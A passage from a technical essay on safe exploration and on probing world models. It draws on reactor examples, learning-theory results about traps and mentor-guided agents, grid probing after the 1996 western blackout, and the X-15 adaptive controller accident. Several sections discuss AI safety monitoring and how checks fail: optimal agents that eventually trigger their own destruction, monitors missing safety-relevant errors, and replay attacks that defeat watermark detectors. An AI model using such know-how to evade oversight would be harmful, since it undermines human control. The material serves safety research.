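| Steps after the failure | No side reaction | Side reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 27 |

The second reactor recovers by itself from deviations below 6.75, but above that its temperature runs away.

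With noise of at most 1 and no probes, the deviation settles within about 1.4 of the target, so the difference between the reactors doesn't matter in ordinary operation. It matters if an outside disturbance can push the deviation past 6.75, or if someone later raises the temperature limit. It also matters if ageing makes the side reaction start at a lower temperature, but certified probes could then detect the reaction. If it started at 4.5, a deviation of 5 would lead to an average of 2.85 at the next step instead of 1.5. So repeating tests close to the limit is useful even if earlier ones found nothing.

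An engineer who assumes the response's slope never exceeds 1 would immediately rule out the second reactor. Under that assumption, the next average after a deviation of 7 could be at most 3.5. But this conclusion would come entirely from the assumption, because the data fit both reactors equally well.

### Small steps, independent backups and copies

Increasing a probe's size in small steps gives the engineer more chances to detect a false assumption before it causes harm. In the example with the unusually large noise, the engineer could increase the push by 0.5 at a time instead of jumping from 2 to 6.7. Pushes up to 4 are safe in the plant. At a push of 2.5, values of b up to 0.6 allow a deviation of at most 2.5, and the plant exceeds this half the time if the noise is now evenly spread between −1 and 1. If each push starts from the target temperature, the set has about a 99% chance of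 becoming empty by the time the push reaches 4.

LoSBO's rule also produces small steps near the safety limit, because the permitted change is the remaining safety margin divided by the slope limit. But small steps give little warning if the response changes abruptly, as it does when the side reaction starts. An engineer taking small steps can also miss slow instability. With a carry-over of 1.0001, a deviation grows by only 1% in 100 steps, so waiting that long between increases would probably not reveal it.

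A backup policy that doesn't use the world model can allow bolder tests. Suppose the reactor has emergency cooling that lowers the temperature by at least 10 units in one step, and the limit of 5 includes a margin, so the equipment can tolerate a brief deviation of 6. At that deviation, the average next value is 1.8 without the side reaction and 4.5 with it. Since the noise is at most 1, a single observation is enough to distinguish the two reactors, and the engineer can use the emergency cooling if the response is worse than either prediction. If damage begins at 5, the engineer can't run this test.

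The backup also depends on assumptions, such as the cooling system's capacity. Opening the valve at normal temperature shows that the valve works, but not that the system can stop a runaway reaction. But the backup's assumptions are separate from the model's, so an error in the model doesn't automatically disable the backup.

Tests on a copy avoid risk to the plant. A small pilot reactor could reveal an unexpected side reaction. But it may lose heat faster than the full-size plant, and so recover from a deviation that the plant would not recover from. A simulator contains the side reaction only if its programmers included it. If they built the simulator from the world model being tested, it will repeat the model's errors.

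An engineer could treat the simulator as approximate and bound its error. Vignola and colleagues allow the initial model to come from a simulator, as long as the norm of its difference from the real system is at most B. Their algorithm checks that each policy is safe in randomly sampled models. For a system with one state variable, their theory requires at least 103 samples for a 99% chance that at least one is close to the real system if B is 2.5, and more than 10²² if B is 10. They report that far fewer samples were enough in practice, but the guarantee doesn't apply to those smaller numbers.

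## Irreversible harm and the limits of exploration

In most of the examples so far, a bad probe pushes the temperature too high until the operator brings it back down. But some harm can't be reversed. Suppose the reactor makes a resin that sets solid if it overheats, after which no command will make the reactor run again. Learning theorists call a state from which the system can't return to normal operation a trap.

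An engineer can't repeat a probe that ended in a trap. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates this with two possible worlds. In one, action a earns a reward of 1 at every step, while action b leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the other, the actions swap roles. Before its first action, an agent has no data to tell which world it is in. Whatever rule it follows, its expected loss in at least one of the worlds grows in proportion to the length of the run.

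### The assumption that mistakes are recoverable

Much of learning theory avoids this problem by assuming ergodicity, which means that some policy can reach any state from any other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, observe that researchers present this as a harmless technical assumption, although it rarely holds in practice. A robot helicopter, for instance, can't recover by itself from a crash.

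Other theorists assume that someone resets the agent at regular intervals, or they judge each choice only against the best the agent could still do from its present state. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) points out that, by the second standard, an agent stuck in a permanently bad state counts as successful, since no action could improve its position.

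Algorithms designed under these assumptions can be dangerous where traps exist. Suppose an agent takes a random action in 1% of steps, and one of its ten actions leads to a trap. Its chance of entering the trap is 0.1% per step, 63% over 1,000 steps, and more than 99% over 5,000. Kosoy notes that algorithms with guaranteed low regret in such settings eventually enter every trap they encounter.

### Why an agent that must become optimal tries everything

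Cohen and colleagues proved that the problem goes deeper than careless random exploration. Their theorem concerns a standard of performance from Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*. Let V(h) be the value of the agent's policy after a history h, meaning its expected discounted future reward, scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 1. Let V*(h) be the value of the best policy from the same point. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if

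V*(h) − V(h) → 0

with probability 1 in every computable environment. These are all the environments whose probabilities a computer program can calculate, including environments that contain traps or change over time. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average shortfall goes to zero, so the agent may keep making serious mistakes as long as they become rare.

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy meets the strong standard for any computable way of discounting. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent, Inq, that meets it with geometric discounting by choosing at random when to explore.

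The theorem also needs the "No Heaven" assumption that the agent's value in the true environment never approaches 1. An agent that already expected almost the maximum reward forever would have no reason to look for anything better.

An event, such as the agent's own destruction, stays accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed sequence of actions would cause it with at least some fixed probability ε. Under these conditions, Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

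The proof uses a hypothetical environment that rewards trying once more. Suppose the highest possible reward in the resin reactor is 0.8 per step, and the agent has fully opened the feed valve on a hot day three times without any benefit. Suppose also that a second reactor behaves identically until the agent does this a fourth time, then gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. A computer program can describe this second reactor, so the agent must become optimal there too. If it never tries a fourth time, its records from the two reactors will be identical, and in the second it will fall short of the optimum by about 0.2 on every hot day. It therefore has to try a fourth time. The same argument then applies to a fifth time, and to every other sequence of actions in every situation that keeps recurring.

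If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the reactor, the agent will eventually destroy it unless the opportunity stops recurring, for example because someone locks the valve. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer cause its own destruction. They prove a slightly weaker result for weakly optimal agents, in which destruction may remain possible in situations that become ever rarer.

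### When a probing programme runs into the theorem

An engineer who tests a reactor model with 15 commands a day doesn't need to become optimal in every computable environment. The argument depends on rival environments that match the true plant until the agent has tried some action a certain number of times, and then change completely. The engineer can rule these out by assuming that the plant's response to a command doesn't depend on how often the command has been given. The engineer may also leave a dangerous command untested and accept that the model's prediction for it is unsupported.

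The problem returns if a probing programme must always be able to refute every rival model that a computer program could describe, with no actions excluded, because its probes would then have to include destructive ones. An operator could ask for this without realising it by requiring that the model be falsifiable in every respect instead of stating which errors matter.

A milder version of the problem affects any long programme in which each probe carries a fixed risk of irreversible harm. If an operator tests the reactor once a day for ten years, and each test has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruining it, the total chance of ruin is about 31%. To keep that chance to 1%, the risk per test must be no more than about 1 in 363,000. The operator can't solve this by testing thoroughly at the start and then stopping, because the reactor can change.

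"Incapacitated" can also sound worse than the outcome it describes. If a mechanical stop prevents the feed valve from opening too far, the reactor's controller can't destroy the reactor that way, and little of value is lost. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it can't destroy itself. They are concerned with advanced agents acting in the world at large, for which losing access to every means of destruction would rule out much else. But the stop has to be reliable, because even a one-in-a-million chance of failure at each attempt leaves destruction accessible, although the theorem doesn't specify when it would happen.

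### Exploring only where return is possible

Moldovan and Abbeel propose letting an agent explore only while it can still return to its starting state. They call a policy δ-safe if, when someone recalls the agent at time T, a return policy can bring it back with probability at least δ. This probability accounts for both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about its surroundings.

The return policy must be a single policy chosen in advance, because even if every plausible world has a way back, the agent may not know which one to take. The agent also can't average the plausible worlds into one model and plan with that. Suppose a rover assigns a 50% chance to its wheels gripping the sand in a crater. If they grip, its first attempt to climb out will succeed, and if they don't, every attempt will fail. In an averaged model each attempt succeeds half the time, so ten attempts appear to give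 a 99.9% chance of escape, when the true chance is 50% however often the rover tries.

Finding out whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for large problems. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to check. They use the averaged model but subtract a penalty at each step for how much the plausible models disagree. For the rover, the penalty reduces the calculated chance of return to zero, so the rover would stay out of the crater even if the engineer required only a 40% chance. The method never overstates the chance of return if the agent's beliefs are sound, but it can rule out useful exploration.

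A δ-safe policy can also be less safe than it sounds, because the probability of return is averaged over the recall time. If each step has a 1% chance of recall, only 4.9% of recalls come after the first 300 steps. A policy that makes return impossible from step 300 onwards can therefore meet a 95% requirement.

The agent has to learn about places before it visits them, so it needs beliefs about how one place relates to another. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) notes that Moldovan and Abbeel assume the agent already knows how to calculate a state's dynamics from its observable features. The SafeMDP algorithm, from *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), offers similar guarantees that the agent can return and takes less computation, but it also needs assumptions about how similar states are to one another.

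Requiring that the system always be able to return to normal operation also rules out testing actions that are irreversible by design. Suppose the resin reactor has a last-resort system that injects a chemical to stop a runaway reaction but ruins the vessel's lining. The operator may rely on the model's prediction for that system more than on any other, but no policy that meets the requirement can test it.

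### Mentee: exploring by handing over control

An agent that can't explore safely by itself may have access to someone who can. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose the actions. Otherwise, it takes the action that maximises expected reward under its current beliefs about the environment.

Mentee hands over control more often when it expects to learn more. The probability of doing so at a given step is

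β = Σ 1/(m²(m+1)) × min(1, ηV(m,k)/m)

where the sum covers every whole number m from 1 upwards and every k from 0 to m − 1. V(m,k) is the information that Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps under the mentor's control. It measures how far Mentee's beliefs about both the environment and the mentor would move. The constant η sets how readily the agent asks. With η = 0.1, an expected gain of 2 bits from a single step adds ½ × 0.2, or 10 percentage points, to the probability. Including the estimates from recent steps makes it likely enough that the mentor stays in control for the whole of an informative stretch.

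Cohen and colleagues prove that β, the probability that Mentee asks the mentor, goes to zero and that Mentee's value eventually at least matches the mentor's. The first result holds because Mentee starts with finite uncertainty. If it kept asking with more than some fixed probability, it would have to gain infinite information.

The test environment for Mentee was a simulated 10 × 10 grid where each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than its mentor and also more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps.

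The guarantee compares Mentee with a mentor who starts from Mentee's current position. If Mentee falls into a trap while acting on its own beliefs, a mentor starting from there could do no better, so the theorem still holds. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only the exploration is safe, and that poor generalisation could lead the agent to destruction when it is not exploring.

The test also used an unusually informative mentor, which moved at random among the safe squares and so let Mentee learn about much of the grid. A mentor that always took the same route to a reward would have taught Mentee little about squares off that route. Mentee would then have stopped asking, because it decides whether to ask based on how much it could learn by following the mentor, which may be much less than it could learn from the best experiment.

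### Delegating one action at a time

Kosoy's agent gives stronger protection against traps, but it needs a complete list of hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes both the environment and how an advisor behaves in it. In every state, the advisor must avoid actions that destroy long-term value and take an optimal action with more than some minimum probability.

The agent periodically samples a hypothesis from its current beliefs and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis it hasn't ruled out. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor never enters a trap. If not, the agent delegates, watches what the advisor does and updates its beliefs. In Kosoy's two worlds, a single delegation is enough, because if the advisor takes action a, then a can't be the action that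 leads to the trap.

The agent drops hypotheses once they become unlikely enough, so it has a small chance of dropping the true one and then entering a trap. Kosoy proves that this risk and the regret both shrink as the agent plans further ahead. Making the planning horizon 16 times longer halves the regret bound and roughly doubles the number of delegations.

These bounds are far from practical. Suppose an agent has ten hypotheses, five actions, and an advisor who chooses an optimal action at least 10% of the time, and each recoverable mistake loses about one step's reward. Even if the theorem's unspecified constant were 1, the agent would need a horizon of about 690 billion steps before the bound guaranteed a loss below a tenth of the maximum reward.

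### How often an agent has to ask

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask at any step what a mentor would do. The goal is for the agent's total chance of catastrophe to approach the mentor's as the run gets longer, while the fraction of steps on which it asks goes to zero.

The agent can apply the mentor's answer to similar situations. If the mentor recommended an action in situation x′, taking that action in situation x changes the chance of catastrophe by at most L times the distance between x and x′, compared with the mentor's own choice in x. This property is called local generalization.

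Even with this assumption, the goal is impossible in general. Suppose the situation is a random number between 0 and 1, there are two possible actions, and L is 1. The range is divided into 10,000 sections, each with its own correct action, and a wrong action adds an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000. Over a million steps, an agent that asks 1,000 questions learns the correct action in at most a tenth of the sections. It has to guess in the rest, so it is wrong about 450,000 times. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor would certainly have avoided it. Plaut and colleagues prove that, for any agent whose share of steps spent asking goes to zero, the gap between the mentor's and the agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe approaches 1 in the worst case.

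The result changes if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is simple enough to learn. For example, the mentor may turn on the cooling whenever the temperature is above some unknown threshold. The agent predicts the mentor's choice from earlier answers, but asks again unless the mentor has already recommended that choice in a sufficiently similar situation. The prediction keeps mistakes rare, and the similarity check limits the harm from each one. Plaut and colleagues prove that the extra chance of catastrophe and the rate of questions then both go to zero, though some cases also require that the situations aren't too concentrated.

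The 2025 paper extends this to systems where an action affects later states. Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place but follows a separate path. The agent therefore does worse in the comparison if it enters a trap the mentor would have avoided, which is not the case in the guarantee for Mentee. Both the regret and the number of questions grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of quantities that describe the state. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

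| Quantities in the state | Share of steps with a question, over a million steps | Steps needed for the share to fall to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 5 | 32% | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

These are upper bounds. The agent starts with no knowledge and learns only from the mentor's answers, so Plaut and colleagues expect that existing data could reduce the bounds considerably. For a system with many state variables, the current theorem allows the agent to ask for help at a large share of steps for longer than any machine will run.

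### What the mentor has to provide

All these results require a mentor who is safe, or at least safe enough to be worth matching. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid a high-stakes application if no such mentor exists for it.

A mentor can act safely without understanding the system. At the sugar mill in Queensland, the controllers had worked adequately for years, although the engineers were wrong about what the flap did. A learner that copied those controllers would have learned a workable policy but gained no evidence against the engineers' false belief. Plaut and colleagues' agents use only the mentor's answers, not the outcomes of their own actions, so they could match the mentor without testing a world model.

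The mentor also has to respond in time. In the theorems, the answer arrives before the agent has to act. In the reactor with the side reaction, the emergency cooling can still bring the temperature back within its limit three steps after the cooling failure, when the deviation is 13.5, but may not be able to after four, when it is 27. The operator therefore has to answer in fewer than four steps.

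The agent also has to know when to ask for help. Plaut and colleagues assume that it can measure perfectly how similar two situations are, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. Nobody has built such a detector. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested several rules for when to ask in CoinRun, a video game in which agents can learn the wrong goal during training. Asking for help consistently improved performance, but agents using rules based on their internal state asked only after they had made mistakes. Further tests suggested that this internal state didn't represent the coin at all, so a change involving the coin would not have looked unfamiliar. If the first mistake leads to a trap, an agent using such a rule would ask too late.

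Finally, the mentor must be willing to visit situations that could expose an error. With the valve that jams at commands of 5 and −5, a cautious operator who never gives a command above 4 will keep the reactor safe, but every demonstration will fit a model in which the valve works normally. An agent that learns only from these demonstrations will stop asking for help without having discovered the jam. Kosoy's condition would require the operator to take the best action at least occasionally in every state, including emergencies, but the agent can see how the operator responds to an emergency only when one occurs.

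The operator could instead agree to run tests that the engineer specifies, such as four commands of 7 near the target temperature with the emergency cooling ready. That would probably expose the jam. But the operator would have to judge whether an action they would not normally take is safe, and the theorems assume only that the mentor's usual choices are safe.

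## Probing in power grids, aircraft, factories and learned world models

Operators of the power grid that links western Canada and the western United States already agree to run tests that engineers specify. Every year the Bonneville Power Administration, a US federal agency that runs much of the transmission network in the Pacific Northwest, deliberately disturbs the grid and measures the response. These tests became routine after a 1996 blackout that the standard planning model could not reproduce.

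### The 1996 blackout

On August 10, 1996, a transmission line in the Pacific Northwest sagged close to a tree and short-circuited. Its power shifted to other lines and voltages fell. Five minutes later, thirteen generating units at the McNary power plant began to shut down one after another because their protection equipment malfunctioned. Power flows across the region started to swing, and the grid broke into four parts. The blackout affected 7.49 million customers, according to *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage* (Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt, 1999).

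After a disturbance, the generators in one region may run slightly fast while those in another run slightly slow, and then swap every few seconds. Engineers call each pattern a mode, and its damping ratio measures how quickly it fades. At a ratio of 10%, each swing is about half as large as the one before. At zero the swings never fade, and below zero they grow. The recordings from 1996 give a ratio near zero at first, then −2.66%, and −7.62% shortly before the grid broke up. At −7.62%, each swing is about 1.6 times as large as the one before.

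Kosterev and colleagues simulated the same sequence of events with the standard planning data, which individual utilities had supplied. In the simulation, the swings faded quickly, the grid stayed stable, and the frequency dropped only 60% as much as it had in reality.

They then corrected the model in five ways. They added detailed descriptions of the Pacific DC Intertie, a high-voltage direct-current line between Oregon and Los Angeles, and of the automatic controls that adjust generation. They also stopped assuming that large steam plants raise their output immediately, and added the voltage controls at several hydroelectric plants. The simulation still had more damping than the real grid, so they adjusted the model of customers' equipment to bring the two closer. The final version gave damping ratios of −2.62% and −6.35% for the two later stages.

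This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kosterev and colleagues already had the recordings when they chose the corrections. It shows that the new model can explain the blackout, but not that it would predict the next one. Kosterev and colleagues called for a continuing effort to improve the models. The regional reliability body later required power plants to undergo performance tests, with updates every five years, according to CIGRE US National Committee's *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015).

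### Probing the western grid

Since 1999, the Bonneville Power Administration has run annual tests that measure how parts of the grid behave together, whereas plant tests check them one at a time. Its *PDCI Probing and Chief Joseph Brake Test Plan* (2025) sets one test for June, when snowmelt drives high hydroelectric output, and another for September, when thermal plants supply more of the power. Engineers vary the power flow on the Pacific DC Intertie and then switch on the Chief Joseph brake, a huge resistor that turns electricity into heat.

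| Start | Signal | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 17:10 | Steady change of +20 MW, then −20 MW | 10 seconds each |
| 17:20 | Noise-like signal of ±20 MW | 100 seconds |
| 17:30 to 17:45 | Sinusoids of ±20 MW at 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 1 cycle per second | Four cycles each |
| 18:15 | The noise-like signal, repeated 12 times | 20 minutes |
| 18:40 | Chief Joseph brake | About half a second |

The signals before 18:00 are for calibration. The intertie must be carrying more than 1,000 MW, so the probe changes its flow by less than 2%. Repeating the noise-like signal lets engineers average the 12 responses, which reduces unrelated noise by a factor of about 3.5. PNNL (2009) reports that tests with signals of the same size roughly doubled the grid's natural noise and caused negligible interference.

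The brake is a much stronger probe. It draws 1,400 MW, according to Trudnowski (2008), and engineers then watch the resulting swings fade. Half a second at that power uses about 190 kilowatt-hours, so the energy costs little. The main risk is causing a large disturbance in a grid that is already close to instability.

Bonneville therefore tests only a healthy grid. If the line between British Columbia and Alberta is in service, the main Alberta mode must have a damping ratio above 9%, so that each swing is at least 43% smaller than the one before. If the line is out of service, a different north-south mode must be above 5%. Four managers must approve the plan, and on the day, the operator who injects the signal checks with the dispatcher and the test director. Any disturbance ends a probing test immediately. The test director can also suspend the sequence for other reasons, including unusual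 oscillations or a peak in the operators' workload.

A grid also produces data without probes, because customers constantly switch equipment on and off. In 2008 Trudnowski judged that estimates from such data were probably not accurate enough for real-time use. *Validating Model-Based Analysis of the British Columbia Modes using Measurements*, by Follum and Trudnowski (2025), describes another problem with such data. Some outside source was driving a persistent oscillation at 0.6 cycles per second, close to the frequency of a natural mode, and this biased the estimates of that mode's frequency and damping.

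Three decades of measurements have corrected several beliefs about the grid. In 1996, engineers knew of two north-south modes and generally thought the slower one was more widespread and troublesome. They now consider the faster one worse, and have since discovered an east-west mode at a similar frequency (Trudnowski, 2026, *Thirty Years after 1996*). Probing doesn't account for all of this progress, because engineers also installed a network of synchronised sensors over the same period.

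### A mode that small probes did not find

Simulations of the western grid had suggested two oscillation modes in British Columbia, and WECC's *Modes of Inter-Area Power Oscillations in the WI* treated this as a hypothesis for field measurements to confirm. Follum and Trudnowski analysed four intertie tests from 2022 to 2024 and saw the first mode clearly in every test, but did not see the second in any of them.

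On two of the same test days, in May 2022 and May 2023, data from the brake insertions did yield estimates of a second mode, though Follum and Trudnowski consider only one of these cases clear. In the case they give figures for, the second mode's amplitude was about a third of the first's. The brake may have revealed the second mode because it is stronger than the intertie signal, or because it acts at a different place on the grid. An engineer who relied on the intertie signal alone would have had no direct evidence of the second mode.

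Follum and Trudnowski's best hypothesis is that the second mode exists but fades quickly and is hard to excite. If so, it poses little danger, so missing it would be acceptable. They add that a grid has thousands of modes in theory, so measurements can't rule one out in practice.

A more serious gap is that the tests could miss a fault that, like the jammed valve in the reactor, appears only at a limit. In 1996, the swings grew after converters on the intertie reached the limits of their controls. Trudnowski points out that the devices meant to damp swings also have small output limits, and often reach them when the grid needs damping most. A 20 MW signal on a healthy grid is unlikely to push equipment that far, and the safety rules forbid testing when the grid is already under stress.

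Probing results can also go out of date before the next test. If Alberta disconnects from the grid, one major mode disappears and another loses damping, so results from June may not describe the grid in July. Continuous monitoring can catch some of these changes between tests. Follum and Trudnowski tracked the first British Columbia mode continuously after choosing combinations of sensors in which it stood out.

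### The X-15's continuous test

Bonneville's engineers decide when to probe, but the MH-96 flight controller tested its own settings throughout a flight. It flew in one of the three X-15s, rocket planes that reached the edge of space between 1959 and 1968. An X-15's control surfaces lost nearly all their effect as the plane climbed into thinner air and regained it within a minute or two on the way down, so the controller had to keep changing its gain, which is how strongly it reacts to an error.

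The MH-96 did this without measuring speed or air density. It raised the gain until the control loop began to oscillate slightly, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset size. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the oscillation marked the critical gain, the value at which the loop was about to become unstable. The small oscillation thus probed a single quantity, and designers did not need accurate knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics.

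The controller flew 65 times and reached an altitude of 354,200 feet. During re-entry, it damped oscillations earlier than the fixed controllers in the other two aircraft. It also hid information from pilots. They generally didn't notice electronic failures in flight, partly because the gain adjusted to compensate. The controller cancelled the small changes in balance from which a pilot can usually tell that the landing gear has moved.

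The controller couldn't reliably distinguish its own probing oscillation from other signals. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's movements often lowered the gain when the loop was far from instability. During re-entry, slack in the mechanical controls delayed the oscillation and left the gain too high. NASA found that most of the time the gain was not near its critical value, although pilots seldom noticed.

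More dangerously, large commands could saturate the electronics and hide the oscillation, so the controller raised the gain even though the loop was already unstable. The oscillation then grew until the control surfaces were moving as fast as they could. On two flights, the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll.

### What caused the 1967 accident

On November 15, 1967, the aircraft with the MH-96 broke up and its pilot, Michael Adams, died. Barshi, Statler and Orr describe the sequence of events in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*.

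| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The X-15 launches from a B-52 |
| 10:31:07 | An experiment's motor starts to arc and disturbs the electrical system |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft leaves the spin in an inverted dive |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 drives the control surfaces into rapid oscillations |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft starts to break up |

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the electrical disturbance precipitated the accident. Nobody had required the experiment to pass environmental tests before installation. They also find that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted the mission when the first malfunctions appeared. They do not attribute the start of the chain of events to the small oscillation that the MH-96 used to set its gain.

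Barshi and colleagues attribute the destruction of the aircraft to the MH-96 controller. Its large oscillations produced the loads that broke the structure, and engineers already knew that it tended to oscillate near its maximum gain. The 1971 NASA report describes the same failure after the spin, when saturation left the aircraft without effective damping or control. So the probe's design contributed, because a method that holds a loop near instability leaves little room for a wrong reading. Barshi and colleagues think the final oscillations would probably not have occurred if Adams had switched the MH-96 off when he took manual control, as the procedure required.

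A probe's effect is easier to separate from other movements when the probe follows a known pattern. NASA engineers, notably Eugene Morelli, identify an aircraft's dynamics in flight by adding small sums of sinusoids to the pilot's commands. Each control surface can have its own frequencies. For example, over a 10-second test, the elevator could move at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 cycles per second and the rudder at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The product of any two of these sinusoids averages zero over the 10 seconds, so an analyst can estimate both surfaces' effects from the same flight.

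A running feedback controller may undermine this separation by moving the rudder in response to the elevator's signal, so the analyst has to use the surfaces' measured positions instead of the intended ones. A nonlinear aircraft can also respond to movements at 0.2 and 0.3 cycles per second with motion at 0.5, which the analyst could mistake for an effect of the elevator. As on the power grid, the analyst learns little from small inputs about what happens when an actuator reaches its limit.

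### Why the sugar mill needed a second experiment

At the sugar mill in Queensland, a strong, known test signal was not enough, because the running controller also affected the data. The old controllers responded only to changes slower than about 0.05 cycles per second. The team wanted a faster one, so it designed test signals with substantial energy up to 0.2 cycles per second and fitted a model to the results.

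The new controller performed poorly. The team compared recordings from the running mill with the design's prediction of how the mill's signals would vary at each frequency. Bitmead reports that this comparison showed the model fitted badly outside the very low frequencies at which the old controllers operated. A second controller, based on the same model but adjusted for the discrepancy, was also unsatisfactory.

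The second controller was still useful for collecting data. It responded faster than the old ones, so repeating the test signals with it running gave the team more information about the frequencies that mattered. The team fitted a new model and designed a third controller, which rejected disturbances quickly and went into regular use. It also happened to reduce the mill's energy consumption significantly.

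Bitmead explains that the mill is nonlinear, so the best-fitting linear model depends on which controller is running. Filtering the old data would not have solved the problem, so the team discarded whole data sets once it had a better controller.

The team expected to extract somewhat less juice while the test signals were on, but nobody measured the loss. Assessing a controller took more than twelve hours of data, because the team had to see how it performed across the full range of sugar cane varieties.

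Bitmead notes that in mobile communications, engineers put a sequence that carries no message in every data packet so that the equipment can keep adapting as conditions change. The sequence permanently takes up a significant share of the capacity, but the system would stop working without it.

### A probe against false sensor readings

A continuous probe can also test whether sensor readings are genuine. In a replay attack, an intruder records a plant's readings during normal operation, then feeds the recording to the controller while tampering with the plant. Prediction errors look normal because the recording came from the real plant. To defend against this, a controller can use physical watermarking, which adds small, secret random changes to its commands. A replayed recording shows the effects of old changes instead of the latest ones, so the controller can detect the replay.

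In the reactor with the corrected model, a genuine reading follows

x(t+1) = 0.3 x(t) + d(t) + e(t)

where d(t) is the secret push. During a replay, the recording contains the effect of some earlier push instead. With pushes of +0.5 or −0.5, an e-process that bets on a replay gains about 0.14 nats per step, so it takes about 50 steps to reach an alarm level of 1,000. The pushes raise the variance of the temperature by 25%. With pushes of 0.2, the variance rises by only 4%, but detection takes about 340 steps.

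These figures are calculated for a simple example, and a real plant could have a better or worse trade-off. The plant has to accept poorer control all the time, because an attack can start at any moment. Watermarking also fails against an intruder who can read the commands and has an accurate model of the plant, because the intruder can calculate the response to each push and add it to the false readings.

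### Who can stop the probe

| Probe | Who or what applies it | How it stops | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid signals | An operator, after checking with the dispatcher and test director | Ends at any disturbance | Faults at equipment limits |
| MH-96 oscillation | The controller, throughout the flight | The pilot switches the controller off | Everything except the critical gain |
| Sugar-mill step test | The team, with feedback removed | The team restores feedback when the chute is nearly full | Effects too small or slow to see in eight minutes |
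| Watermark | The controller, continuously | The operator switches it off | Intruders who can simulate the response |

The grid and the X-15 differ most in what they require of the person who has to intervene. Bonneville can suspend a test when its operators are too busy. Adams had to switch off the MH-96 during an emergency, and the evidence indicates that he forgot. Barshi and colleagues describe his workload at the time as extremely high. An abort procedure offers little protection if the person responsible for it is likely to be overloaded when it is needed.

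The grid test also has a clear starting condition, because engineers check the damping before they disturb anything. The MH-96, by contrast, continued its test after an electrical fault had made its readings unreliable. A watermark could have the same problem, since its disturbances continue during a plant fault unless someone has specified when to stop them.

### Monitoring learned world models

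A learned world model may be harder to check than a model of a grid, because some systems stop generating its predictions after deployment. In their 2026 survey of world-model safety, Wang and colleagues distinguish systems that plan with a model while they operate from those that use it only to train a policy on imagined experience. A policy trained this way may not use the model after deployment, but it can still retain the model's errors. To monitor prediction errors, an engineer would have to keep the model running alongside the policy.

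Other models predict too little for monitoring to be informative. MuZero, which plans by searching through possible actions, learns to predict rewards and the value of its position, but not what it would observe. Wang and colleagues warn that two situations can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a way that matters for safety. A delivery robot's model could predict the arrival time correctly while ignoring a person close to its path. The reward errors would be small and provide no warning.

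If a person occupies 1% of an image, a model that predicts whole images could get every pixel of that person wrong and still predict 99% of the image correctly. An engineer who monitors only the average error could miss this, so the monitor needs to measure errors in the quantities that safety depends on, such as the person's position.

Planning exposes some of a model's errors. Wang and colleagues note that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Taking such an action reveals the error, though possibly only after causing harm. Errors in the other direction can last much longer, because the planner avoids actions that the model wrongly predicts will fail, just as the shop abandoned the better price.

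The proposal for guaranteed safe AI, introduced in the first section, depends heavily on such a model. It requires a world model that describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves, within the model, that the system meets the specification. Before 1996, a verifier using the western grid's planning data could have correctly proved that the simulated grid would survive the August 10 sequence, although the real grid did not.

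A probing programme could test a model's predictions under conditions that ordinary operation rarely produces. In ActSafe's experiments, for example, a learned model guided its own exploration, but only in simulation. The grid, aircraft and factory programmes tested engineering models or individual control settings, so none of them deliberately probed a deployed learned world model. Whether anyone already does this is an open question.

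## How much probing is worth its cost

Bonneville's grid tests take a couple of hours twice a year, while a watermark disturbs a plant at every step. Control theorists have worked out how much probing gives the best performance for one important case, an unknown linear system that doesn't change. They measure performance by regret, which here means how much worse a controller does than the best linear controller for the true system.

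### Why regret grows as the square root of time

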